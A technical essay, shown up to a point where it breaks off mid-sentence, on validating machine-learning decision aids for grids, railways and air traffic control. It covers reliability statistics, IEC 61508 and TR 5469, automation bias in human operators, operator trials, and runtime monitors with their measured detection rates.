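IEC lists conditions for using the formula. The test cases must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, the test runs must be statistically independent, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect failures. The system must also stay the same throughout, because the calculation assumes a constant *p*.

Test cases that come from a few long events are often not independent. Suppose a model makes 3,000 correct forecasts during 25 storms. If the forecasts were all independent, the company could rule out a failure probability above 0.1 percent. But if the forecasts within each storm are so similar that they succeed or fail together, the company has only 25 independent trials and can rule out only a failure probability above 11 percent.

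Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the test data be identical to the distribution in use, not merely similar. Their example is software that stops performing its critical function when a special combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. That combination never occurs in the operating history. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the history.

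Failures must also be visible. If the model misses an overload but an operator happens to reroute power before it occurs, the failure goes unnoticed. Factors that assessors don't know about can also affect the software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

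A learned model with fixed parameters satisfies some of these conditions well because its output depends only on its current input, but a language-model assistant that stores operators' corrections does not satisfy them, because its output also depends on those corrections.

### A rare condition missing from the test set

Suppose 2 percent of overloads occur in a strong north wind. The model misses half of these and detects all the others, so it misses one overload in 100. The company tests it on 2,995 overloads from before the wind farm opened, none of which involve the new flows. The model passes every test, and the company states with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, although the true rate is ten times that.

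More tests of the same kind would make the company's claim less accurate. After 29,956 of them, the company would claim fewer than one miss in 10,000 and be wrong by a factor of 100.

The formula works for rare conditions if the test includes them. If the company had drawn 2,995 overloads at random from current operation, about 60 would have involved a strong north wind, and the model would have missed about 30 of them. The error comes from leaving the condition out, and no calculation based on the remaining results can reveal it. The same error occurs if conditions change after the test, which engineers call drift.

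### The limits argued in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot support the most demanding reliability claims. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as digital flight controls, with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a system would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

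Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined reliability growth models, which use the times between successive failures to predict a program's reliability after its latest repair. In one earlier experiment, removing six faults had lowered a program's failure probability from 98 percent to 0.08 percent per input. The researchers extended this trend to the flight-control target and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

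Growth models suit learned models even less. They assume that each repair improves the program, which retraining does not guarantee.

Redundancy did not solve the problem either. Engineers can have several teams write the same program separately and combine the results by voting, but the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could confirm this assumption at such low failure rates.

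Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met these requirements.

These arguments concern extreme targets. Butler and Finelli used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3 and 4 in continuous operation. They acknowledged an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They added that few real-time systems are like this, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

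The grid model is closer to this exception, since it forecasts only every five minutes and must meet a much weaker target. But the quick tests still need realistic storms as inputs.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Peter Bishop questions the target. Other safeguards may prevent a software failure from causing an accident, and developers can correct a fault after it has caused a failure. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary of his argument, these two facts can cap the expected number of accidents. The argument fits a grid where relays disconnect overloaded lines regardless of the model's forecast, but it is weaker if the first failure can cause a regional blackout.

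### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

The formula for failure-free tests leaves out everything assessors knew beforehand, such as how carefully the developers worked or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results, but it ordinarily requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible value of *p*, and they can rarely justify so much detail.

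Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few prior statements. It then calculates with the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with them. Suppose that assessors have prior confidence *θ* that the failure probability is at most *ε*, and want to show that it is at most *p*. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly *ε* if they are right and only just above *p* if they are wrong. After *n* failure-free tests, their confidence is at least:

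*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Assessors who are already 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 need 830 tests to become 95 percent confident that it is at most one in 1,000. The simple formula required 2,995. If their prior confidence is only 50 percent, they need 3,270 tests, so prior evidence this weak does not reduce the amount of testing.

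Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied the method to a protection system for a nuclear plant without assuming that the tests were independent. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure probability may be very likely to pass a long series of correlated tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also covers the case in which future runs of the software depend on one another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure, which may be more useful to an operator than a limit on *p*.

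The 90 percent is hard to justify for a learned model. Assessors of conventional software can point to established development methods and the record of similar products, but a new forecasting model for one network has little comparable history. Prior confidence can be misplaced even for well-studied systems. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong".

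### Oversampling dangerous cases

TR 5469 suggests testing rare events with severe consequences more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This helps because most cases in a representative test are ordinary. Among 3,000 representative overloads, about 60 involve a strong north wind. If the model detects all 3,000, the company can rule out an overall miss rate above 0.1 percent, but for overloads in a strong north wind it can rule out only miss rates above about 5 percent.

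The company could instead test 1,500 north-wind overloads and 1,500 others. If the model detects them all, the limit for north-wind overloads falls to 0.2 percent. The overall limit rises to about 0.2 percent because fewer tests cover the ordinary cases. This trade-off is worthwhile if a blackout is most likely in a north wind.

The raw failure rate in such a test no longer matches the failure rate in normal service. If the model misses 15 of the north-wind overloads, or 1 percent of them, and none of the others, it fails 0.5 percent of the tests. But north-wind overloads make up only 2 percent of real overloads, so the estimated miss rate in service is 1 percent of 2 percent, or one in 5,000. TR 5469 recommends oversampling in the same passage that says the statistics depend on test data being similar to production data, but it does not mention that weighting the results by how often each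 condition occurs in service would reconcile the two.

### Calculating system reliability from its parts

Car makers face the same shortage of dangerous cases. Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for the attempt to prove a finished vehicle safe by road tests alone, which would take a large fleet many years. They measure the parts of the system separately and combine the results in a simulation that draws traffic situations and sensor errors at random to estimate the remaining risk.

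In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. From these results, the researchers estimate that the complete system fails 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

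This assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is plausible because they are a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. But if one encounter in 10,000 happens in conditions that make two of them fail at once, the failure probability is about ten times higher than calculated, and 1,000 encounters will probably not reveal it.

A validated grid simulator can likewise generate thousands of storms. The formula then gives an upper bound on the failure probability in the simulated grid. Applying this bound to the real grid also requires evidence that the simulator generates each kind of storm as often as it occurs in reality.

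### Can a systematic failure have a probability?

Some engineers object to all such figures for software because a program doesn't wear out and always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so it seems to have no failure probability. Butler and Finelli accept that software is either correct or incorrect, but answer that inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so errors occur at random during the plant's operation. In Ladkin and Littlewood's mathematical version, whether the program is correct for a given input is fixed, and the failure probability is the chance that the next input is one it gets wrong.

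On this view, the failure probability depends on both the software and its use. The same forecasting model can have a failure probability of 0.1 percent in one region and 5 percent in a windier one, so a supplier cannot quote a single figure for every customer.

IEC 61508 sets a failure probability for the complete safety function, but for software it relies mainly on required techniques. Applying them gives an element a systematic capability, graded from 1 to 4, which expresses confidence that the element is free enough of systematic faults for use at the corresponding SIL. IEC's 2025 draft of the new part 3 grades the techniques for avoiding and controlling faults against the required systematic capability. According to IEC, the third edition of part 2 also clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element has achieved.

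Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a reliability target for the function without requiring developers to demonstrate the reliability of the software in it. They believe such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508-3 does highly recommend probabilistic testing for software validation at SIL 4, although part 7 states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

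TR 5469 takes a more statistical approach to learned models. It suggests treating an AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for its maximum error. The amount of test data should depend partly on the probability of risk reduction that the hazard analysis requires. TR 5469 describes it as relatively novel to extend such assumptions from random hardware failures and "proven in use" software to AI.

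Moving to a statistical approach makes sense because the experience behind the required techniques comes from conventional software. But the approach depends on knowing how often each kind of input will occur, which is hardest to establish in the complex environments where learned models are most useful. The resulting figure also covers only the model. If an operator has to act on the model's warnings, the reliability of the model and operator together has to be assessed separately.

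### Proven in use

Instead of running new tests, a supplier can use a product's past operation as evidence. Annex D gives guidelines for doing this with existing software such as operating systems and program libraries. In IEC's example, software built to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after a long enough period of successful operation in many applications. Suppliers can add up the hours from several sites only if:

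- the sites use the identical version of the software
- the inputs have a similar operational profile
- an effective system exists for reporting and documenting failures
- the conditions for the statistical formula hold

Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers skip these conditions and "just 'put in the numbers'". They describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, seemingly ample for a SIL 3 claim. What the system does at any moment can depend on everything since it was switched on, so one trial is a whole run from start to shutdown, and no two runs have the same sequence of inputs. The client would have to show that future runs will follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do so in practice.

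IEC has revised Annex D in the forthcoming third edition of part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". Clearer wording may discourage careless claims, but a model that changes often will still lack the operating history needed to support one.

Suppose that a supplier has installed forecasting models on 40 grids, each trained on its own grid's records, and that they have run for two years without a dangerous failure. The total of about 700,000 hours would be enough for the lenient end of SIL 1 if the models were identical and faced similar conditions, but they are 40 different versions with 17,520 hours each. If the supplier also retrains them every month, each version runs for at most about 730 hours. At 95 percent confidence, a month without failure rules out only rates above one failure in 244 hours, which is about 400 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

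## Validating decisions made by a person who relies on AI

Tests of a grid company's forecasting model measure only the model's performance. A forecast leads to a decision only after it appears on a screen and an operator notices it, understands it and follows a procedure. The company therefore has to validate the model, display, operator and procedure together.

The model, the display and the operating procedure can each pass their own tests while the decision fails. Suppose the model warns of an overload 30 minutes ahead, as required, but the warning appears on the second page of the display and the operator takes 10 minutes to find it. Following the procedure, the operator then asks a power station to reduce its output, which takes 25 minutes. All three meet their specifications, but the reduction is completed five minutes after the overload begins.

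The result also depends on whether the operator has information besides the aid's screen to compare the forecast with. An operator with a separate calculation of the next hour's flows, for example, may notice that a forecast of 88 percent is too low.

### Counting the overloads that get through

Suppose the aid misses 1 overload in 100. With illustrative figures for the operator, this is what happens to 1,000 overloads:

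| | Operator has independent instruments | Operator sees only the aid's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads the aid misses | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, the operator catches | 9 | 2 |
| Missed overloads that get through | 1 | 8 |

The model and its test report are the same in both columns, but eight times as many missed overloads get past an operator who relies on what the aid shows.

The table leaves out the 990 overloads that the aid does warn of. Let *m* be the share of overloads the aid misses, *c* the share of those that the operator catches, and *r* the share of warnings to which the operator responds correctly and in time. The share of all overloads that get through is:

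*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)

With the 90 percent response rate assumed in the earlier storm example, another 99 overloads get through, bringing the totals to 100 in the left column and 107 in the right. A model that missed only 1 overload in 1,000 would hardly change these totals, so the company could spend its whole budget on a better model and gain almost nothing. Raising the response rate to 99 percent would cut the totals to about 11 and 18.

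The company has to measure *c* on overloads that the aid has missed. Operators who spot nine out of ten overloads overall may spot a smaller share of these, because a late measurement or an unfamiliar wind pattern can cause errors by both the operators and the model. The operator's independent check also has to be a forecast, such as a conventional power-flow calculation, and an error in shared weather data will affect both forecasts.

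### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. In the grid example, an operator might overlook a line missing from the ranked list or carry out a harmful action ranked first.

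Some of the clearest error rates come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

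| Experience of the radiologist | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group's 19.8 percent is close to the catch rate of 2 in 10 in the grid calculation. At the most experienced group's rate, between five and six missed overloads in 1,000 would get through instead of eight. These figures do not apply directly to a control room, because the task was different and no real AI was involved. But the radiologists could see the mammogram itself, so they had independent evidence.

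An average gain in accuracy can hide losses in cases where the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, students reassessed images after seeing the AI's decisions and heatmaps, which highlight parts of an image. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall, but this combined a rise of 13.0 points where the AI was correct with a fall of 9.6 points where it was wrong.

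Other research suggests that experiments can exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the nine that found it, those that also tested experts on their own tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

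Control-room operators have good reasons to be careful, so their catch rate may be better than 2 in 10. But they use the same aid every day, and *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance on AI recommendations increased with repeated use, even when sessions were short and spread over a longer period. A trial in operators' first week with an aid may therefore overestimate their later catch rate.

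### Experiments with plant operators and air traffic controllers

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 47 chemical engineering students operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. All had on-screen procedures for handling alarms, and about half also had an AI panel that named the cause of a predicted fault and suggested exact control settings. The students dealt with failures such as a faulty pressure controller, in scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes.

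The group with AI reacted faster, set the controls more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness, the understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. The discrepancy may arise because participants in the AI group who followed the AI's advice more closely scored higher on one of the two measures. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the experiment does not show how participants would have handled bad advice.

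A wider experiment on the same simulator had 92 participants, mostly master's students, in four groups. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe problems in the sessions that no test of the model alone could have revealed. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps while using them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to follow a procedure fully. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

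Ranking alarms by importance is a much simpler change than adding AI, and it also made a difference in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). In the hardest scenario, which produced a flood of alarms, participants with a ranked list made significantly fewer errors than those with a plain list. The two easier scenarios showed no significant difference in errors. An operator who wants to show that an AI aid is worth having should therefore compare it with a well-designed conventional display, because almost any aid would look good next to a poor one.

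Researchers at the British company NATS and their partners have tested AI agents for air traffic control as if they were trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which adapt exercises from the company's five-month basic course. An instructor watches an agent control simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen, and grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 scenarios.

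This method uses expert judgement where there is no simple measure of good traffic control. However, it does not cover communication or human factors, and no controller works with the agent during the test. A pass would show how well the agent controls traffic alone, but not how well a controller would decide with its help.

There is less evidence from railways. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) includes an experiment in which 33 people from a university's participant pool judged an AI that made no errors, missed people, or both missed people and raised false alarms. Their judgements are weak evidence of how a trained dispatcher would act on such an AI's output.

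### What AI4REALNET has tested

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, running from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its most relevant published test with operators is of GridOptions, the tool for managing line congestion at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an earlier method for testing machine-learning advice in grid control, which had been tried on a single pilot participant.

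Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed all of them without help. The others asked for help with some, but nobody failed a task. The average score for task success was 90 out of 100, and the score for trust was 69. The researchers also recorded three operators carrying out larger tasks. These operators followed the expected steps and rated the workload as minimal.

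These results show that the operators can use the tool, but not whether they notice when it is wrong, because the test included no situations in which the AI offered a poorer solution. The researchers recommend adding such situations and testing under a higher workload. They had also chosen two of the three operators in the recorded sessions for their excellent results in the first part, so the sample was not random.

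The project has prepared broader tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report for the year to September 2025, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators. The project has also developed software that simulates cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. The report gives no error rates for operators. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Bessa, 2026), schedules the integration of the software components at the French grid operator RTE for April 2026 and a final release for March 2027.

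In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) tested a railway dispatching method in a simulator. They report no user studies and no measured effect on dispatchers. Several of them also worked on the conceptual framework of AI4REALNET. The project has produced tools and protocols that could be used to measure how often operators catch an AI's errors, but it has not yet published that figure.

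### What the standards provide

The third edition of IEC 61508 adds more detailed competence requirements but still limits its human-factors requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. A hazard analysis could therefore list "operator does not notice a missing line" as a cause of a blackout. Measuring how often this happens requires a trial with operators. A certificate of competence cannot replace the trial, because a competent operator can still overlook something that the screen does not show.

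In the process industry, analysts who apply IEC 61511 give numerical credit for an operator's response to an alarm, usually for reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. This credit covers the whole chain from the sensor to the operator's action. It normally requires that the alarm be independent of the failure it warns about, and that the operator have a defined action and enough time to take it.

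The conditions matter because, in the grid calculation, an operator who catches nine out of ten missed overloads reduces their number by a factor of 10, while one who catches two out of ten reduces it by a factor of only 1.25. The storm example would not qualify for the full credit either. Its model warns of five out of six overloads, so an operator who relied on it could reduce the risk by at most a factor of six, even by responding correctly to every warning.

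IEC 62682, a standard for managing alarm systems in the process industry, treats an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. Engineers have to justify each alarm by stating its cause, the consequence of ignoring it and what the operator should do. Applying these requirements to an AI aid would improve its warnings. They would help less with a line for which the aid gives no warning, because there is no alarm to justify, rank or respond to.

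Two other standards, both for control rooms, support validating people and equipment together. ISO 11064 covers the ergonomic design of control centres, from layout to displays, and includes principles for evaluating the result. IEC 60964 covers the main control rooms of nuclear plants. Designers who follow it analyse which functions to give to people and which to machines, then verify and validate the design.

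A company using an AI aid would still have to decide which of the aid's errors to include in its validation. It could invite experienced operators, use realistic scenarios and measure the operators' workload, but include only cases in which the aid's forecast is right. TR 5469 does not guide this choice, since it offers no method for information given to end users.

### Whether a human in the loop lowers risk

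Companies often present a human decision as the safeguard against a faulty model. How well this safeguard works depends on how often the person corrects the model's errors and how often the person rejects correct output. Suppose the grid company compares its operator with an automatic system that acts on every warning. The model misses 10 of every 1,000 overloads, and the automatic system lets these through. An operator with independent instruments catches nine of the 10, but loses this advantage by ignoring or rejecting nine of the 990 correct warnings, or one in 110. An operator who sees only what the aid displays catches two, and loses the advantage by ignoring or rejecting two correct warnings, or one in 495.

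At the 90 percent response rate, the operator with independent instruments would let through 100 overloads, ten times as many as the automatic system. This comparison is too favourable to automation because it leaves out false warnings. If the aid gives one false warning for every two correct ones, the automatic system makes 495 unnecessary changes to the grid. An operator who recognises half the false warnings prevents about 250 of these changes, some of which might have overloaded another line.

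TR 5469 warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add risk, as in its black ice example. It suggests a "what if" simulation for human supervisors, but this would give the grid operator an independent check only if the simulation did not start from the aid's forecast.

The evidence partly supports the reply from defenders of human control that independent displays, training and enough time restore its value. Separate information lets people catch errors, but the radiologists had such information and still often followed the wrong suggestion. Forming an opinion first does not fully solve the problem either. In the radiography experiment, participants interpreted each image before seeing the AI's feedback, and the students still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong.

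Integrating an AI aid into an operator's main screens can also make its output harder to distinguish from measured data. German train dispatchers accept or reject AI recommendations that appear on a separate display. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, DB InfraGO planned to move these recommendations into the dispatching screens by December 2026. Dispatchers would no longer have to look back and forth between displays, but designers would have to keep the AI's output clearly distinct from measured train positions.

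There is better evidence for training and experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the United States Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that controllers worked safely with imperfect tools because they knew from experience where the tools were unreliable and how to work around them. It is hard for operators to keep this knowledge current when a supplier retrains the model every month. For example, an operator may have learned to distrust the model's forecasts in a north wind, but the new version may fail during heatwaves instead.

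The aid can also weaken the skill operators need to check it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes air traffic systems so autonomous that controllers no longer have to simulate flight paths in their heads. That simulation is an independent check on the system, and controllers may lose the skill if they rarely practise it.

People need time to check AI recommendations because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. Pilots interviewed for research summarised in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected the idea of checking every recommendation.

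If one check takes eight minutes and the aid updates its forecasts every five, the grid operator cannot check every forecast, so the procedure has to specify which ones to check. A rule such as "check every line above 85 percent" would include a line forecast at 88 percent but exclude one that the model wrongly puts at 60. The company should therefore also select some checks by conditions that do not depend on the forecast, such as high wind or a neighbouring line out of service.

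### Why an explanation from the same model is not independent evidence

An explanation supports a forecast only if it would probably look different when the forecast was wrong. Suppose 1 forecast in 100 is seriously wrong, and a separate calculation conflicts with 90 percent of the wrong forecasts and 5 percent of the right ones. If the calculation matches a forecast, the probability that the forecast is wrong falls to about 1 in 940. Suppose also that the AI's explanations look convincing for 95 percent of right forecasts and 95 percent of wrong ones. A convincing explanation alone then leaves the probability at 1 in 100, although the operator may feel much more certain.

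Explanations from the same model are likely to have this weakness because they depend on the same inputs, parameters and training data. If the model has never learned how a strong north wind affects a line, its explanation of the 88 percent forecast will probably not mention the wind as a danger. TR 5469 lists separate teams, training data and sensors among the ways to make redundant AI components fail differently. An explanation generated by the forecasting model has none of these forms of separation. TR 5469 also notes that an explanation taken from the middle layers of a neural network cannot justify safe behaviour on its own, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it.

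Using a language model to write the explanation does not solve the problem if it receives only the forecasting model's data. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found that such explainers can produce well-formed but wrong accounts of another system's behaviour. The researchers assumed that these accounts would mislead operators but did not test this.

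Experiments suggest that explaining an AI's suggestions can make people more likely to follow wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and paid online participants on educational decisions and found that wrong AI suggestions led people to wrong decisions with or without an explanation. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, tutors were wrong in 66 percent of cases and online participants in about 76 percent. One type of explanation significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

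Explanations are more useful when the person can check them against independent knowledge. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents that displayed which aircraft they had identified as relevant. One agent treated a faster aircraft as at risk of catching up with a slower one. A controller saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and used their own expertise to conclude that the agent was too cautious.

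GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against several options, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect to reduce over-reliance. This helps operators compare the options and choose between them, but if they all depend on the same load forecast, an error in that forecast can make a bad option look good.

### Designing a trial with operators

A validation trial for the grid aid should include correct forecasts, missed overloads, false warnings and late data, along with the alarms and telephone calls of a normal shift. Some sessions should use the best conventional display without the aid, so that the company can see what the aid changes. The main results would be how often operators catch overloads that the aid misses, respond to its correct warnings and reject its false ones.

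To show with 95 percent confidence that its operators catch at least nine out of ten overloads the AI misses, a company needs them to catch 29 out of 29 staged misses. If it has 12 operators and each catches one staged miss, it can show only that they catch at least 78 percent. Giving each operator several staged misses provides less evidence than giving the same number of misses to different operators, because someone who notices one is more likely to notice the next.

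The trial also cannot reproduce how rarely the aid fails. If the aid misses one overload in 100, operators would have to work through about 2,900 overloads to encounter 29 misses. The company therefore has to stage misses more often than they occur in service, which will probably make operators more watchful. It can reduce this effect by spreading the misses over many otherwise ordinary sessions and not announcing them, but it should still treat the measured catch rate as optimistic and use a lower one in its safety calculation.

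## Monitoring, fallback and updates after deployment

Tests of the model and trials with operators cover the grid company's aid only as it was before it entered service. Afterwards, hardware wears out, the grid changes and the supplier delivers new versions of the model. The company therefore has to keep checking the aid, have a fallback for when a check fails, and control every change.

### Two kinds of monitoring

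Functional safety engineers mainly monitor equipment for failed hardware. They use diagnostics, which are automatic self-tests that run during normal service. A relay might check its memory every minute, for example. Diagnostics miss some faults, such as a circuit breaker whose contacts have stuck together. Technicians look for these with proof tests. To test the breaker, they feed in a current above the limit and see whether it opens.

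If hidden faults occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour and technicians test every *T* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The average probability that the relay fails when an overload occurs is then about *λT*/2. With *λ* = 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ and a test every year (8,760 hours), this probability is 0.001, or the one failure in 1,000 overloads assumed in earlier examples. Testing every six months would halve the probability.

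More frequent testing does not make a learned model more accurate. Suppose technicians store 1,000 inputs with the outputs the model gave on release day, then rerun the inputs every month and compare the results. This would reveal a damaged memory chip or the wrong software version. But if the model forecast a load of 88 percent on release day for a line that will reach 106 percent, it will forecast 88 percent again and pass. The company also needs a way to check whether a model that runs without fault is still accurate.

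The term "fault detection" can refer to either kind of monitoring. TR 5469's comments on IEC 61508-3 interpret it for AI as checking for shifts in the operating domain, new kinds of objects and changes in the world. But a supplier who advertises an aid with fault detection may mean only that the computer checks its memory.

### The architectures in clause 10

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal state during operation and triggers a safe response. Clause 10 of TR 5469 prefers a design that tolerates failures to one that relies only on improving the model. It describes several architectures, which designers can combine:

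| Architecture | Grid example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Flags weather and flows unlike the training data | The model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones |
| Output monitor | Rejects forecasts outside set limits or far from a second model's | Needs a limit that separates right from wrong |
| Supervisor with a safe set | Blocks switching that would overload a line | Tight limits leave the model little to decide |
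| Redundant models with voting | Warns if two of three models forecast an overload | The models may make the same errors |
| Conventional backup | Replaces the forecast with a power-flow calculation | Works only if a monitor triggers the switch |

An input monitor that checks each variable separately will miss many gaps in the training data. For example, the data may include winds of 25 metres per second and winds from the north, but no north winds of 25 metres per second. Such a wind would pass separate checks on speed and direction. A detector that has learned which values occur together can flag it.

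Monitors can also check the model's internal state. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, lists three targets for monitoring: the input, the output and the "situation representation", which here means the model's internal representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) states that established methods exist for the first two but not the third. It proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features on which the model normally relies are absent.

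The backup can be a conventional controller or switching off the power. Switching off may stop a machine safely, but it doesn't help a company that has to maintain supply. A backup also needs its own proof tests, because a program that runs only when the model fails can be broken for months before anyone notices.

### A safe set for a train

A fixed limit often doesn't protect a system that takes time to respond. Suppose an AI system drives a train at speed *v* towards a red signal at distance *d*, and the brakes can slow the train at a rate of *b*. The train needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the safe set is:

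*S* = {(*d*, *v*): *h*(*d*, *v*) ≥ 0}, where *h*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

The AI chooses an acceleration *u*, which is −*b* under full braking. As the train moves, *h* changes at the rate:

d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*)

Under full braking this rate is zero, so a train in the safe set can always stay in it until it stops. In general, a set is safe in this sense if, for every state in it, at least one command keeps the system inside. The supervisor can let the AI choose any command while *h* is positive, but must apply full braking when *h* reaches zero.

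In practice, the supervisor checks at intervals, so each check has to account for the train's movement before the next one. At 30 metres per second and with *b* = 0.75 metres per second squared, the train needs 600 metres to stop. Suppose the supervisor checks once a second and the AI requests an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. One second later, the train would have travelled 30 metres and would need another 620 metres to stop. The supervisor therefore allows the request only if the signal is at least about 650 metres away. Keeping a constant speed requires 630 metres, and at any shorter distance the train has to brake. At this speed, a rule that made the train brake only within 100 metres of the signal would not stop it in time.

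The main advantage of this argument is that it holds however the AI chooses its commands, but it does depend on the train's braking. If wet rails reduce *b* to 0.5, the train needs 900 metres to stop, and a supervisor still set to 0.75 would brake too late to stop it before the signal. Engineers therefore have to use the worst braking they expect, so the supervisor intervenes earlier than necessary on dry days. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the output can constrain a model so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using the model.

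### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Some of the clearest measurements of monitor performance come from camera systems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways absent from the training data.

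The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation. The unfamiliar-input monitor compared brightness and three other image properties with the training images. The internal-state monitor compared values from one of the network's last layers with those it had produced for correct detections. The paper reports results as shares of all images, from which the following rates can be calculated:

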